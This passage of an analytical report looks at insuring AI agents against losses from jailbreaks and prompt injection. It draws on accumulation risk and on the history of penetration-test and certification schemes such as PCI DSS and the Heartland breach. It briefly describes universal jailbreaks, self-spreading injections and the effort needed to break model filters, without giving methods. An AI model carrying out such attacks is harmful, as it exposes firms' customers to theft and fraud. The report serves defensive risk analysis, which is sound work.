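Accumulation is the build-up of losses across many policies from a single cause. Suppose an insurer has 200 policies, each with a 2% chance per year of a $500,000 loss. It should expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 claims a year, for a total of $2 million. That average is the same whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared weakness, but annual losses vary much more if the weakness is shared.

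| | Independent failures | One fully shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 1.8% | 98% |
| Chance of losing at least $5 million | 0.7% | 2% |
| Chance of losing $100 million | Practically zero | 2% |

An insurer with independent risks could almost always pay its claims from a reserve of a few million dollars. With a fully shared risk, it would need access to $100 million. It would also have a 90% chance of going five years without a claim, and it could easily mistake those years for evidence that the systems were secure.

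Real portfolios probably fall between these extremes, and even a small chance of a shared failure can account for most of the losses in the worst years. Suppose that each year, each policy has a 1.5% chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.5% chance of an attack that hits all 200. The expected loss is still $2 million. The loss that is reached or exceeded once in 100 years on average is about $4 million, but the once-in-250-years loss is at least $100 million. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to estimate both the 100-year and 250-year losses for AI.

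### Dependence on a few model providers

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. If the 200 policies matched that share, at least 54 would depend on the same provider, and a failure that hit all of them would cost at least $27 million. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three providers, so the 80% figure may be rough.

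Shared software built on top of the model creates the same problem. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability that could have leaked customer records and affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. An insurer that spread its policies across model providers could still have had every policy exposed through that platform.

Leung and colleagues studied 55 AI threats and consider dependence on a few models the only new problem for insurability among them. Insurers normally rely on losses being independent, so that when one customer has a loss, most others don't. The researchers found no publicly described product that covers losses that build up across insurers from this dependence. One possible remedy is a catastrophe bond, which passes extreme losses to investors, but the market hasn't agreed on how to define the event that would trigger payment.

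According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but could not price a failure in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once. The $100 million loss in the example is well below those amounts, but 10,000 policies on the same terms could produce a loss of $5 billion.

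Firms in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, have given similar warnings. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, thinks such losses could spread quickly across industries and countries and are hard to model with existing methods. According to Global Reinsurance, Swiss Re Institute says losses could also build up across cyber, liability and business interruption policies. An insurer that counts only its AI policies could therefore underestimate its exposure.

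Testing might make it more likely that one attack works on many systems. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Gallagher Re argues that developers who chase the same narrow benchmarks may make their models more alike. The article also cites a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, with estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. The outage shows how costly a failure at a shared supplier can be, but not that a jailbreak could cause losses on the same scale.

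### Why a shared weakness may not hit every policy

Some specialists are less worried. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter discussed the thesis that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers. The analysts still expected AI to make cyber losses more frequent and more severe.

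Trout and colleagues note that nobody has yet caused a major loss with a universal jailbreak or a prompt injection that spreads itself between agents. Unlike a hurricane, which hits many properties at once, a jailbreak usually has to be used against each target separately. Suppose 30% of the 200 firms had given their agents enough access to cause an insured loss, and attackers reached a fifth of those firms before a repair. The insurer would receive 12 claims, totaling $6 million. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the total depends on the agents' tools and permissions. An injection that spread itself could reach far more of the firms before anyone repaired the weakness.

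Central patching limits how long an attack keeps working. A provider that hosts its own model can block an attack for every customer at once, while firms that run their own copies of an open model must each install a fix. But a faulty update or forced shutdown of a hosted model also affects every customer at once.

Many application developers keep a backup model from another provider. This helps with an outage but much less with a jailbreak, because switching models does not recover stolen records and the same attack may work on the backup. Using several software vendors may not help either if they all build on one model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about the AI that insurers use in their own calculations.

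Policy limits give the insurer the strongest protection. Leung and colleagues call the possible loss unbounded because the number of firms using these models keeps growing, but a single insurer can cap its loss by limiting the payout on each policy and the number of policies it sells. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently rely on limits in the tens of millions of dollars and on exclusions for large failures at model providers. Even so, 200 policies with yearly limits of $20 million each could cost an insurer $4 billion a year in the worst case. Losses above the limits would fall on the policyholders and the people they harmed.

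An insurer can at least find out which policies share a weakness. If it records the model, version, agent platform and permissions behind each policy, it can count the exposed policies when someone publishes a new attack. It can then ask for tests of that attack, starting with the agents that can move money or read customer records.

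## What penetration tests and security certificates have been able to certify

Banks, retailers and insurers have relied on point-in-time security tests for decades. The most familiar is the penetration test, an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to break into a computer system and report the weaknesses found. Penetration tests go out of date as firms change their systems and attackers learn new methods, much as jailbreak tests do. Four established schemes handle this in different ways.

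| Scheme | What a pass means | How long it lasts | Who chooses the tester | What forces a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | The firm met the standard's requirements at the assessment | One year | The firm | Twelve months, or a significant change |
| SOC 2 Type 1 (service companies) | The firm's controls had a suitable design on one date | No set period | The firm | Nothing, though customers may ask for a newer report |
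| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls also worked throughout a past period | No set period | The firm | Nothing, though firms generally repeat it yearly |
| Common Criteria (security products) | One version of a product met stated requirements | Five years | The developer | Expiry, or a major change to the product |
| DORA threat-led test (European finance) | The test followed the rules | Up to three years, as a rule | The bank, within legal limits | Three years, or sooner if the regulator asks |

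### Yearly tests and quarterly scans

PCI DSS is the security standard that five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, impose on businesses that handle card data. Larger merchants must pass a check by a qualified security assessor, while smaller ones can certify themselves, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a 2009 hearing. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, made version 4.0.1 the only active version after 31 December 2024.

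WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces the current rule on attacks from outside a firm's network. The firm must run a penetration test, using a method it defines itself, at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to its infrastructure or applications. The tester can be an employee if they are qualified and organisationally independent. A newly published attack does not by itself trigger a test, although the rule's stated aim is to test as often as new threats require.

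Automated scans partly fill that gap by checking more often for known weaknesses. According to Penetrify (2026), an approved vendor must carry out the quarterly external scans. Schellman, an assessment firm, says a company needs four clean scans from the past year to comply but only one at its first assessment, so a first certificate rests on less evidence than a later one.

Many firms keep card data on a separate part of their network so that fewer of their systems fall under the PCI Data Security Standard. The PCI Security Standards Council requires service providers that do this to test the separation every six months and after any change to it. The rule is useful because, if a firm is wrong about the separation, its most important weakness can be in a system that the assessment doesn't cover.

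### A date or a period

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, such as how it grants access to customer data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and Schellman notes that firms can fix any gaps beforehand. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period. Schellman says the period is typically 3 to 12 months, while Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives 6 to 18 months and calls 12 common. A buyer who hears only that a vendor "has a Type 2" therefore does not know how much evidence there is or how old it is.

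A Type 2 report still covers only a past period. It also depends on management's own description of the system, which the auditor examines (US Department of Labor, 2022). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report does not relieve the customer of responsibility for risk.

A jailbreak test, like a Type 1 report, covers one moment. To get evidence covering a period, the vendor of the customer-service assistant could also hire an auditor to confirm that, from January to December, it ran its attack suite after every update, fixed the weaknesses it found and banned abusive accounts. The audit would be good evidence about the vendor's practices, which probably change more slowly than its model, but it would not show that the assistant resisted attack in any given month.

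### A stated version and a stated attacker

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products such as firewalls and smart cards. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* stresses that a certificate means independent evaluators have checked specific security functions to a specified level of rigour, not that the product is secure. The developer hires an approved laboratory, which assesses whether an attacker of a given strength could defeat the product. Evaluators score that strength by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. A cost to jailbreak combines these factors into one dollar figure, so an underwriter cannot tell whether an attack needs a rare expert or just many queries.

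Certificates used to have no end date. A 2019 resolution limited them to five years by default, but *Certificate validity* (2021), from the scheme's development board (CCDB), states that certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance" because nobody can predict new attacks. The five years only determine how long a certificate stays on the public list of certified products. Evaluators have to reassess the product against current attacks before its certificate can be renewed.

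CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) requires a developer that changes a certified product to analyse how the change affects security. The developer can keep the certificate after a minor change, but a major change needs a new evaluation. This works for a firewall with a few releases a year, but it would be a heavy burden for an AI developer that updates its filters every day.

PSA Certified, a chip security scheme, sets no expiry dates for its certificates. It warns that confidence in a certificate will diminish with time and leaves readers to judge by how much. But it recommends an urgent review when a developer learns of a vulnerability that is likely to affect security. An AI certificate would need a similar review when new jailbreaks are published.

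### Attacks on a bank's live systems

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms in the EU. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from the Austrian financial regulator, lists tests of critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes, upgrades or incidents. Firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) requires this at least every three years, though the regulator can ask for more or fewer tests.

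The testers attack live systems, including outsourced ones, and the regulator has to validate the scope, according to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.26*. The bank hires the testers, though the most significant banks must use external ones. DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide, gives a minimum of 12 weeks of active attack, much longer than the vendor's 12-day test of its assistant. The attack is followed by reports and an exercise in which attackers and defenders work through the results together.

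The regulator then issues an attestation. The European Union's *Article 14 Attestation* (2025) governs its contents. The attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, so a bank can receive one even if the testers broke in. This is sensible, because banks that had to repel the testers to pass would have a reason to hire weak ones. A certifier of AI systems could likewise certify that a vendor had undergone a demanding test and dealt with the findings, and leave the success rate to a separate report for the underwriter.

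### What went wrong at Heartland

PCI DSS has the best-documented failures of the four schemes. The security company Trustwave assessed Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor for merchants, as compliant in 2007 and 2008. A hacker still broke in and exposed about 130 million card accounts. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* describes this as the largest breach on record at the time. Later litigation produced an unusually detailed timeline.

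| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2007 | A payroll application on Heartland's office network becomes vulnerable |
| August and September 2007 | Trustwave scans Heartland's systems, but not that application |
| December 2007 | A hacker plants malware through the application; Heartland notices within two days but fails to remove all of it |
| January to April 2008 | Trustwave assesses Heartland and reports that it complies |
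| May 2008 | The malware reaches the network that processes card payments |
| October 2008 | Visa alerts Heartland to fraud that suggests a breach |
| January 2009 | Heartland confirms the breach |

The scope of the scans is the most direct explanation. The rules required scans only of systems connected to card processing. Heartland intended its office network to be separate, but investigators found at least three connections between it and the card network. The rules made Heartland ultimately responsible for defining the scope, but the insurers' expert argued that Trustwave should have noticed the connections. Trustwave's 2008 report mentioned remote access to the card network in three places.

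The system may also have changed after Trustwave ran its 2007 scans. Nobody had direct evidence that the payroll application was connected to the card network at the time. If it was connected later, the scope of the scans was correct when Trustwave ran them and became wrong afterwards.

Even a scan with the right scope might have missed the weakness. The hacker used SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the application runs it as a database command. A Trustwave employee testified that an automated scan may or may not catch such a flaw.

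Heartland also contributed by telling Trustwave that it had found a vulnerability without fully disclosing that someone had already exploited it. Both a Trustwave employee and the insurers' expert said that assessors would have been much more diligent if they had seen evidence of a breach. Visa later concluded that the payroll weakness and the remote connections both violated the standard, which means Heartland had not been fully compliant.

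These explanations call for different remedies. An insurer can address a scope problem by asking for a list of everything connected to the system, and later changes by requiring notice of them. If the test missed a weakness, the remedy is a better test. If the customer-service assistant also read customers' emails, a test that sent only chat messages would repeat Heartland's scope problem.

### Target, Hannaford and the wider pattern

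Trustwave certified the retailer Target as compliant on 20 September 2013. Thieves began stealing card data from its stores 68 days later and took details of about 40 million cards. In *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*, Mulligan (2014), then Target's finance chief, told the Senate that an intruder had used a vendor's stolen credentials to get in and put malware on the checkout registers. He did not say whether Target had stopped complying, changed its systems or had the weakness all along. The short interval does not show that the weakness existed at certification, because a firm can make a serious mistake the day after an assessment.

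The House Committee on Homeland Security obtained documents showing that the grocery chain Hannaford Brothers learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Hannaford received its certification the next day. The intrusion was under way while the assessor was finishing the work, so a change made after certification cannot be the main explanation for it.

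Jones and Chan (2015), in *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System*, summarised Visa's forensic reports on breached US merchants. Most of the large merchants had completed a PCI DSS assessment before the breach, but their systems "did not reflect what was assessed". The systems may have changed after the assessment, or the assessor may never have seen them properly. None of the small merchants had completed an assessment, but many small merchants that escaped a breach may not have completed one either. Only a comparison with those merchants, or with insurance claims data, could show whether assessments protect small firms.

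### The reply that no breached firm had complied

At the 2009 hearing, Bob Russo, who ran the PCI Security Standards Council, said the council had "never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance" at the time of a breach. He compared an assessment to a snapshot and security to a feature film in which the firm has to comply in every frame. A firm could comply on the day of the report and fail soon afterwards, for example by installing a software patch late. CU Times (2009) reported that Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, had made the same claim about breached firms that month.

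Russo was right that compliance in March does not establish compliance in May. But finding violations at breached firms is weak evidence that the standard works. After a breach, investigators examine the firm much more closely than the assessor did, and if the standard is demanding, they will nearly always find a lapse. Suppose a standard has 200 detailed requirements, and a typical firm has an independent 1% chance of failing each one on a given day. Its chance of full compliance is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so investigators would find a violation at about 87% of firms, whether or not the firms had been attacked. A violation explains a breach only if it helped the attacker, as the payroll weakness did at Heartland.

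Securosis' *Some Follow-Up Questions for Bob Russo, General Manager of the PCI Council* asked whether the Council would ever publicly uphold the certification of a firm that had been breached. If every breach retroactively cancels the certificate, it gives no assurance to anyone who relied on it. An AI vendor could similarly argue after a jailbreak that its certificate didn't apply, because the customer's settings differed slightly from the tested ones. A buyer can guard against this by agreeing with the vendor in advance which differences matter.

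Yvette Clarke, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, said the standards had some value but called it a myth that compliance was enough to keep a company secure. She also wanted more frequent penetration tests, but the minimum is still one a year.

### What became of lawsuits against assessors

An insurer that pays for a breach at a certified firm may try to recover the money from the assessor. Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid out $20 million and $10 million respectively, then sued the assessor, Trustwave, in 2018. According to Dark Reading, Trustwave replied that its assessment was no guarantee against a breach and that it had never managed Heartland's security.

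In 2019 a Delaware court dismissed the insurers' claims as filed too late, except those for indemnification, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. In March 2024 it declined to decide the remaining claims without a trial. The two sides disputed which of several contracts applied, whether Trustwave had worked with proper care, and whether Heartland had broken its own duty to report a suspected breach.

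One ruling shows that an insurer may recover little from an assessor whose contract caps its liability. The 2007 contract limited Trustwave's liability to the fees it had received, which the insurers put at about $80,000, less than 0.3% of what they had paid. The judge did not decide whether the clause covered indemnification but held that it would be enforceable if it did. The judge reasoned that a company does not become its client's insurer just by selling security services, and would have to charge far more if it did.

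The insurers also lost evidence because of the delay. By the time they demanded payment in 2018, Trustwave had discarded its working papers from the 2008 assessment, and the judge refused to hold this against the company. An insurer that relies on a jailbreak test should therefore get its own copy of the logs at the start.

Other cases have not established much more. The insurer National Union sued Trustwave over a breach at the payments company Euronet. A Delaware judge let some claims proceed and dismissed others but allowed National Union to bring them again, according to JD Supra. JD Supra's *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA. v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc* explains that Delaware law does not imply a warranty that an inspection report is accurate. A client can still sue for breach of contract, but inspection contracts often limit damages.

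After the Target breach, two banks sued Target and Trustwave for at least $5 million. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* reports that they dropped the case soon afterwards without giving a reason. SC Magazine's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out* reports that Trustwave's chief executive had publicly denied monitoring Target's network. No court ruled on the quality of the assessment in that case.

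Insurers may have more success suing the company that ran the breached system. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers’ Subrogation Claims* (2026) reports that Delaware's top court revived claims against the software vendor Blackbaud by insurers that had paid for its customers' losses. The insurers still have to prove that Blackbaud's breach of contract was a substantial factor in the damage. With an AI product, an insurer may likewise have a stronger claim under the vendor's contract than under the tester's.

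### Safes that resist for 30 minutes

Makers of burglary-resistant safes sell a more modest assurance. Insurers use it, and nobody takes it to mean that a burglar could never open the safe. In the American system run by the testing organisation UL, a safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack with specified hand and power tools, and one rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes. The clock runs only while the tools are working on the safe.

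An insurer can compare a safe's rating in minutes with how quickly guards respond to an alarm. If guards reach a jeweller's shop in ten minutes, a 30-minute safe leaves a reasonable margin. The insurer can also limit its loss by capping the value of jewellery it covers in a safe with that rating.

Much of this would work for AI. "Two experts who knew the design of the filters found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours" has the same form and is more informative than "secure". The UK AI Security Institute already records how many hours its staff need to jailbreak a system. A cap on the refunds an assistant can issue limits losses in the same way as a limit on the jewellery in the safe, and it still applies if the jailbreak succeeds.

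The analogy fails mainly because a jailbreak is much easier to repeat than a safe burglary. To open 200 TL-30 safes, burglars must work for at least 100 hours at 200 separate places, risking arrest at each. The institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop. If pasting it into an assistant takes a minute, and it works on 200 assistants built on that model, the total is 9 hours and 20 minutes, or less than three minutes per assistant. The average falls as the number of targets grows, and people who didn't develop the attack can use it too. A published flaw in a widely used electronic safe lock would be a closer comparison, but a burglar would still have to visit each safe.

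Minutes of resistance are also less useful without an alarm. A burglar has to finish before someone arrives, but a person attacking an AI system can stop and resume next week, open another account, or practise on an open model. Hours of resistance help an insurer only to the extent that the provider notices the attack and stops it. The 660,000 queries that the institute needed to break Anthropic's filters are a serious obstacle if the provider bans accounts quickly, but otherwise they only add time and expense.

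### Which features carry over to AI

Several features of the older schemes would suit a jailbreak certificate with little change. The certificate could name the exact version and filters, as Common Criteria does, and describe the attacker the system resisted. It could require a new test after significant changes as well as after a fixed time, and require someone other than the vendor to approve the scope, as DORA does. An auditor could add evidence about the vendor's practices over a whole year.

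The validity periods would be too long for jailbreak test results. The invented rates of change used earlier for a vendor's assistant average 1.5 changes a year that would invalidate a result. At that rate, a result would have about a one in 1,800 chance of still holding after five years.

The older schemes also depend on firms being able to repair what testers find. Programmers fix an SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. They can then repeat the attack to check that it fails, and have good reason to think that rewording it will not help. A language model processes its instructions and the user's material as one stream of text, and its tendency to follow the wrong part is spread across billions of numbers learned in training, so developers have no faulty line of code to replace. They can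 train the model further or add a filter, but either may block the reported prompt and leave similar ones working, as the UK institute expected of OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6.

This contrast has limits, because software patches can also be incomplete. A flaw in an old program may stay open for years because customers never install the patch, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change a filter for every customer within hours. Designers can also restore some of the missing separation outside the model, as CaMeL does by fixing an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data.

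A retest after a repair has to cover more for an AI system than for a payment network. Repeating the reported jailbreak can show only that the vendor has dealt with that prompt. The testers also need to try variations they have not shown the vendor, and to try each one several times because the model's answers vary. They also need to count how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, because a vendor whose customers complain about refusals may later loosen the filter.

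## Which security evidence has predicted cyber insurance claims

An insurer can use a security test or certificate to choose customers or set premiums only if firms with good results go on to make fewer or smaller claims. Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s, long enough to check. Firms' answers to security questionnaires, signs of weakness visible from the internet, and one government-backed certificate all correlate with claims. Most of this evidence comes from insurers, brokers and security companies, all of which have products to sell.

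### Questionnaire answers

In its 2023 report *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with its US claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and reported incidents that caused no insured loss. For each security measure, it divided the rate of these events among companies without the measure by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the measure were twice as likely to have an event.

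| Measure | Companies that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (software that enforces secure settings on every system) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Control over who can administer individual computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 |

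The ratio for hardening is the most striking, but it depends on the 4% of companies that lacked it. Marsh McLennan gives an overall event rate of 9.6% and doesn't say how many companies it studied. If that rate covers the same companies, about 45% of those without hardening had an event, compared with 8% of the rest. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 18 of the 40 companies without hardening, and if only 14 of them had an event, the ratio would fall to 4.3.

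The patching results suggest that the ratios partly measure how careful a company is in general. Quickly patching critical flaws should prevent more attacks than quickly patching high-severity ones, which are less dangerous, yet it has a lower ratio. A likely explanation is that only unusually diligent companies hurry to patch the less urgent flaws, and those companies do many other things well. Marsh McLennan analyzed each measure separately, so each ratio includes the effect of everything else that tends to accompany the measure.

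Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Companies that required it for all administrator accounts were about 18% more likely to have an event than companies that did not. MFA is very unlikely to have caused the attacks. Perhaps companies that had more to steal, or had recently been attacked, were more likely to adopt it. Companies that used MFA for remote access, administrators and sensitive data did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

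MFA looks far stronger in direct tests. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (2024), Seymour, who works for the insurer Coalition, and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, cite a study in which MFA cut compromises of accounts with leaked passwords by 98.56%. They conclude that MFA protects individual accounts very well but is less effective across a whole organisation. An attacker can look for an account or server that the firm forgot to cover, or get in without a password. An underwriter should expect a similar gap between an AI filter's score in a jailbreak test and its effect on claims.

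### Scans from outside the firm

An external scan checks a firm's internet-facing systems for open entry points and outdated software. An insurer can run one without relying on the firm's own account of its security. Seymour and Woods collected results from studies that compared scans with claims and presented them to US insurance regulators.

| Insurer | What the firm had | Reported difference in claims |
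|---|---|---|
| Coalition | A critical vulnerability left unresolved | 33% more likely |
| Coalition | Remote desktop access open to the internet | 2.5 times more likely |
| Coalition | Software its maker no longer supported | 3.7 times more likely |
| Coalition | Cisco ASA devices exposed to the internet | 4.7 times more likely |
| At-Bay | Self-managed remote access from Cisco or Citrix | 11 times more likely |

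Gallagher Re found that patching speed was the most important technical predictor of claims. Marsh McLennan studied 365,000 companies and found a statistically significant link between incidents and security ratings sold by the scanning company Bitsight. In a sample that large, though, even a difference too small to affect a premium can be statistically significant.

A large ratio between claim rates can also reflect a small difference in cost. At-Bay found a claim rate of 0.19% among firms that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers and 0.07% among firms that used Google's cloud service. The first group was 2.7 times as likely to claim, but the difference is only 12 claims per 10,000 firms. If the average claim cost $100,000, that would justify adding about $120 to the premium.

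Seymour and Woods acknowledge that this research uses "no modern econometrics", so it lacks the statistical methods economists use to separate causes from correlations. Attackers may target a particular device because it is popular, and a firm that still runs old software may have other problems that explain its claims. Once an insurer finds that a device predicts claims, it refuses firms that use it or makes them add protection, so the device may predict claims much less well among the remaining customers. Attackers also change their methods, and Seymour and Woods ask whether ransomware gangs will still target the same remote access products in three years.

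In 2021 Woods and Rainer Böhme systematically reviewed the academic research and concluded that it did not yet show which security measures reduce harm.

### The UK figure of 92% fewer claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of technical protection. At the basic level, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems.

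Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports, using 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. By October 2024 the figure had become 92%, and the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in a speech that "we can now prove" the scheme works, according to the UK government's text. The government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the 92% figure but does not give the number of claims or the method.

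The change from 80% to 92% fewer claims means that certified organisations went from making 20 claims to making 8 for every 100 made by an equal number of uncertified ones. It seems more likely that the groups or the method changed, or that the claims were few enough for chance to matter, than that the certificate became more than twice as effective.

Certified organisations are also unusual. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed certified organisations, and they thought it highly likely that they would have put the protections in place anyway. According to the evaluation, they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

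Suppose, as an invented example, that careful firms have a 0.5% chance of a claim each year, careless firms have a 5% chance, and certification doesn't change either. If 95% of certified firms are careful, their average claim rate is 0.73%. If 40% of other firms are careful, their average rate is 3.2%. The claim rate would then be 77% lower among certified firms, even though certification prevented no claims.

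An insurer could still use such a certificate to help identify the careful firms among today's applicants. But if the insurer offered a large discount to anyone with a certificate, careless firms would start getting certified too. Once all firms were certified, their claim rate would be about 3.2%, and the insurer would be giving the discount without getting fewer claims. Seymour and Woods likewise say that correlation is enough for choosing customers, but that insurers need to know whether a security measure itself reduces claims before they offer discounts for it.

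Firm size also complicates the comparison. According to IASME, which runs the scheme, UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get up to £25,000 of free insurance with their certificate. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 76% of certified organisations with fewer than ten staff had taken this cover, compared with 10% of those with at least 250. If the government's figures come from the free policy, they are weak evidence about large firms and leave out claims that certified firms made on bigger policies elsewhere.

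Finally, a fall in claims need not mean an equal fall in attacks, because a firm may not notice a breach or may pay for a small one itself. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed organisations that use Cyber Essentials to manage their suppliers and asked whether they had seen fewer incidents since they began doing so. Of these, 8% said yes, 35% said no, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

### Does a penetration test predict claims?

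None of these studies isolates the effect of a penetration test. The closest evidence comes from Marsh McLennan's 2025 update of its questionnaire research, which covered thousands of organisations. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that organisations that rehearsed their response to an attack and ran red-team tests had better outcomes. Penetration testing, regular assessments and automated patching were also more strongly linked to lower risk than some other ways of managing vulnerabilities.

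Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives a figure only for incident response rehearsals. Companies that held them regularly were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. The difference is modest, and firms that rehearse probably take other precautions too. Marsh also sells penetration tests, so it benefits if clients believe that testing reduces claims.

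The update also compared firms by whether they run tests, not by their results. A firm whose testers broke in within an hour would answer "Do you run penetration tests?" the same way as a firm whose testers found nothing. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for pricing AI insurance from jailbreak results. Even in conventional security, research offers some support for giving credit to firms that test, but hardly any for basing the premium on what the testers found.

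A randomised trial could measure the effect of testing, but it would have to be large. In Marsh McLennan's first study, 9.6% of firms had an event in a given year. If the trial's untested firms had the same rate and testing cut it by 13%, the trial would need about 8,200 tested firms and 8,200 untested ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The UK government could get a better idea of what testing adds, at much lower cost, by separating the claims figures for the two levels of Cyber Essentials. Both levels require the same protections, but only Plus includes independent testing. In the year to June 2025, certification bodies issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates. Firms that choose Plus may be more careful to begin with, so testing might not explain all of any difference in claims.

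### From yearly questionnaires to scanning during the policy

Cyber insurers used to rely mainly on questionnaires, though they knew the answers were unreliable and long forms lost them sales. Heavy ransomware losses around 2020 forced many to change. One insurer quoted by Seymour and Woods overhauled its ransomware underwriting in 2020, but admitted that the new approach came from "my understanding and not from real data".

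More insurers then began to scan applicants' systems from outside, and some now keep scanning after selling the policy. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, says penetration tests usually take place when a policy starts or at its yearly renewal. Monitoring can reveal problems that arise between tests. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to patch it. Coalition also runs decoy systems that attract criminals and reveal new attack methods.

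External scanning suits cyber insurance because many attacks start at systems that a scanner can detect. Coalition traced 45% of its 2024 ransomware claims to VPN remote access software and another 18% to remote desktop systems. A scanner cannot detect a firm's backups or most of its internal network. Testing AI from outside would have a similar limit. An insurer could send test prompts to a retailer's public chatbot, but it would need the retailer's help to find out which customer records the chatbot can access.

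Warnings also help only if the firm acts on them, and small firms often lack the staff to fix what an insurer finds. In one survey cited by the Geneva Association, 32.5% of respondents were unaware of any free security services in their policy or did not know whether it included them.

Insurers made little use of external security scores, at least until 2022. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied policies sold through one of the largest US insurance brokers between 2019 and 2022. According to the Geneva Association's summary of the study, riskier firms were more likely to buy cover. In 2021 and 2022, firms' own questionnaire answers helped predict whether they obtained cover, but their external security scores did not. The scores also had little effect on premiums. Insurers mostly controlled their risk by limiting how much cover they sold.

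They may have had good reasons, since usually only large insurers had access to the scores, and scoring companies sometimes revised old scores after an incident. An old score that is lowered after a breach will seem in hindsight to have predicted it, but would not have helped an underwriter beforehand. Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after they bought cover, which is encouraging for insurers.

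### Did insurers improve security or only the paperwork?

Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS paper on AI insurance that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify customers' security. Insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, did not systematically pool incident data, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. They therefore priced risk but did not do much to reduce it. Allen draws on a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced. Insurers arguably also helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

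There is a good deal of evidence that insurers changed what firms do about security. Sophos (2024), which sells security products, surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders, and 76% said their companies had invested in better defences to qualify for insurance. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that in Marsh McLennan's data, the share of organisations with advanced security software on their computers rose from 82% to 91% between 2023 and 2025, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%.

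The increase in patching may partly reflect a looser definition. In the 2023 report, 53% was the share of companies aiming to patch critical flaws within seven days, but the 89% may include companies with longer targets. The ransomware attacks that led insurers to demand better security also gave companies their own reasons to improve it, so the whole increase can't be attributed to insurers.

Allen writes elsewhere in the paper that cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that underwriters did not discipline risk. The claim that insurers "never" verified security also seems too strong, since they now scan firms' systems from outside, and some scans use authorised access to the internal network. But Allen is right about the central weakness, which is that insurers persuaded many firms to buy security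 tools and say they used them, but often could not check until a firm filed a claim.

### *Travelers v. International Control Services*

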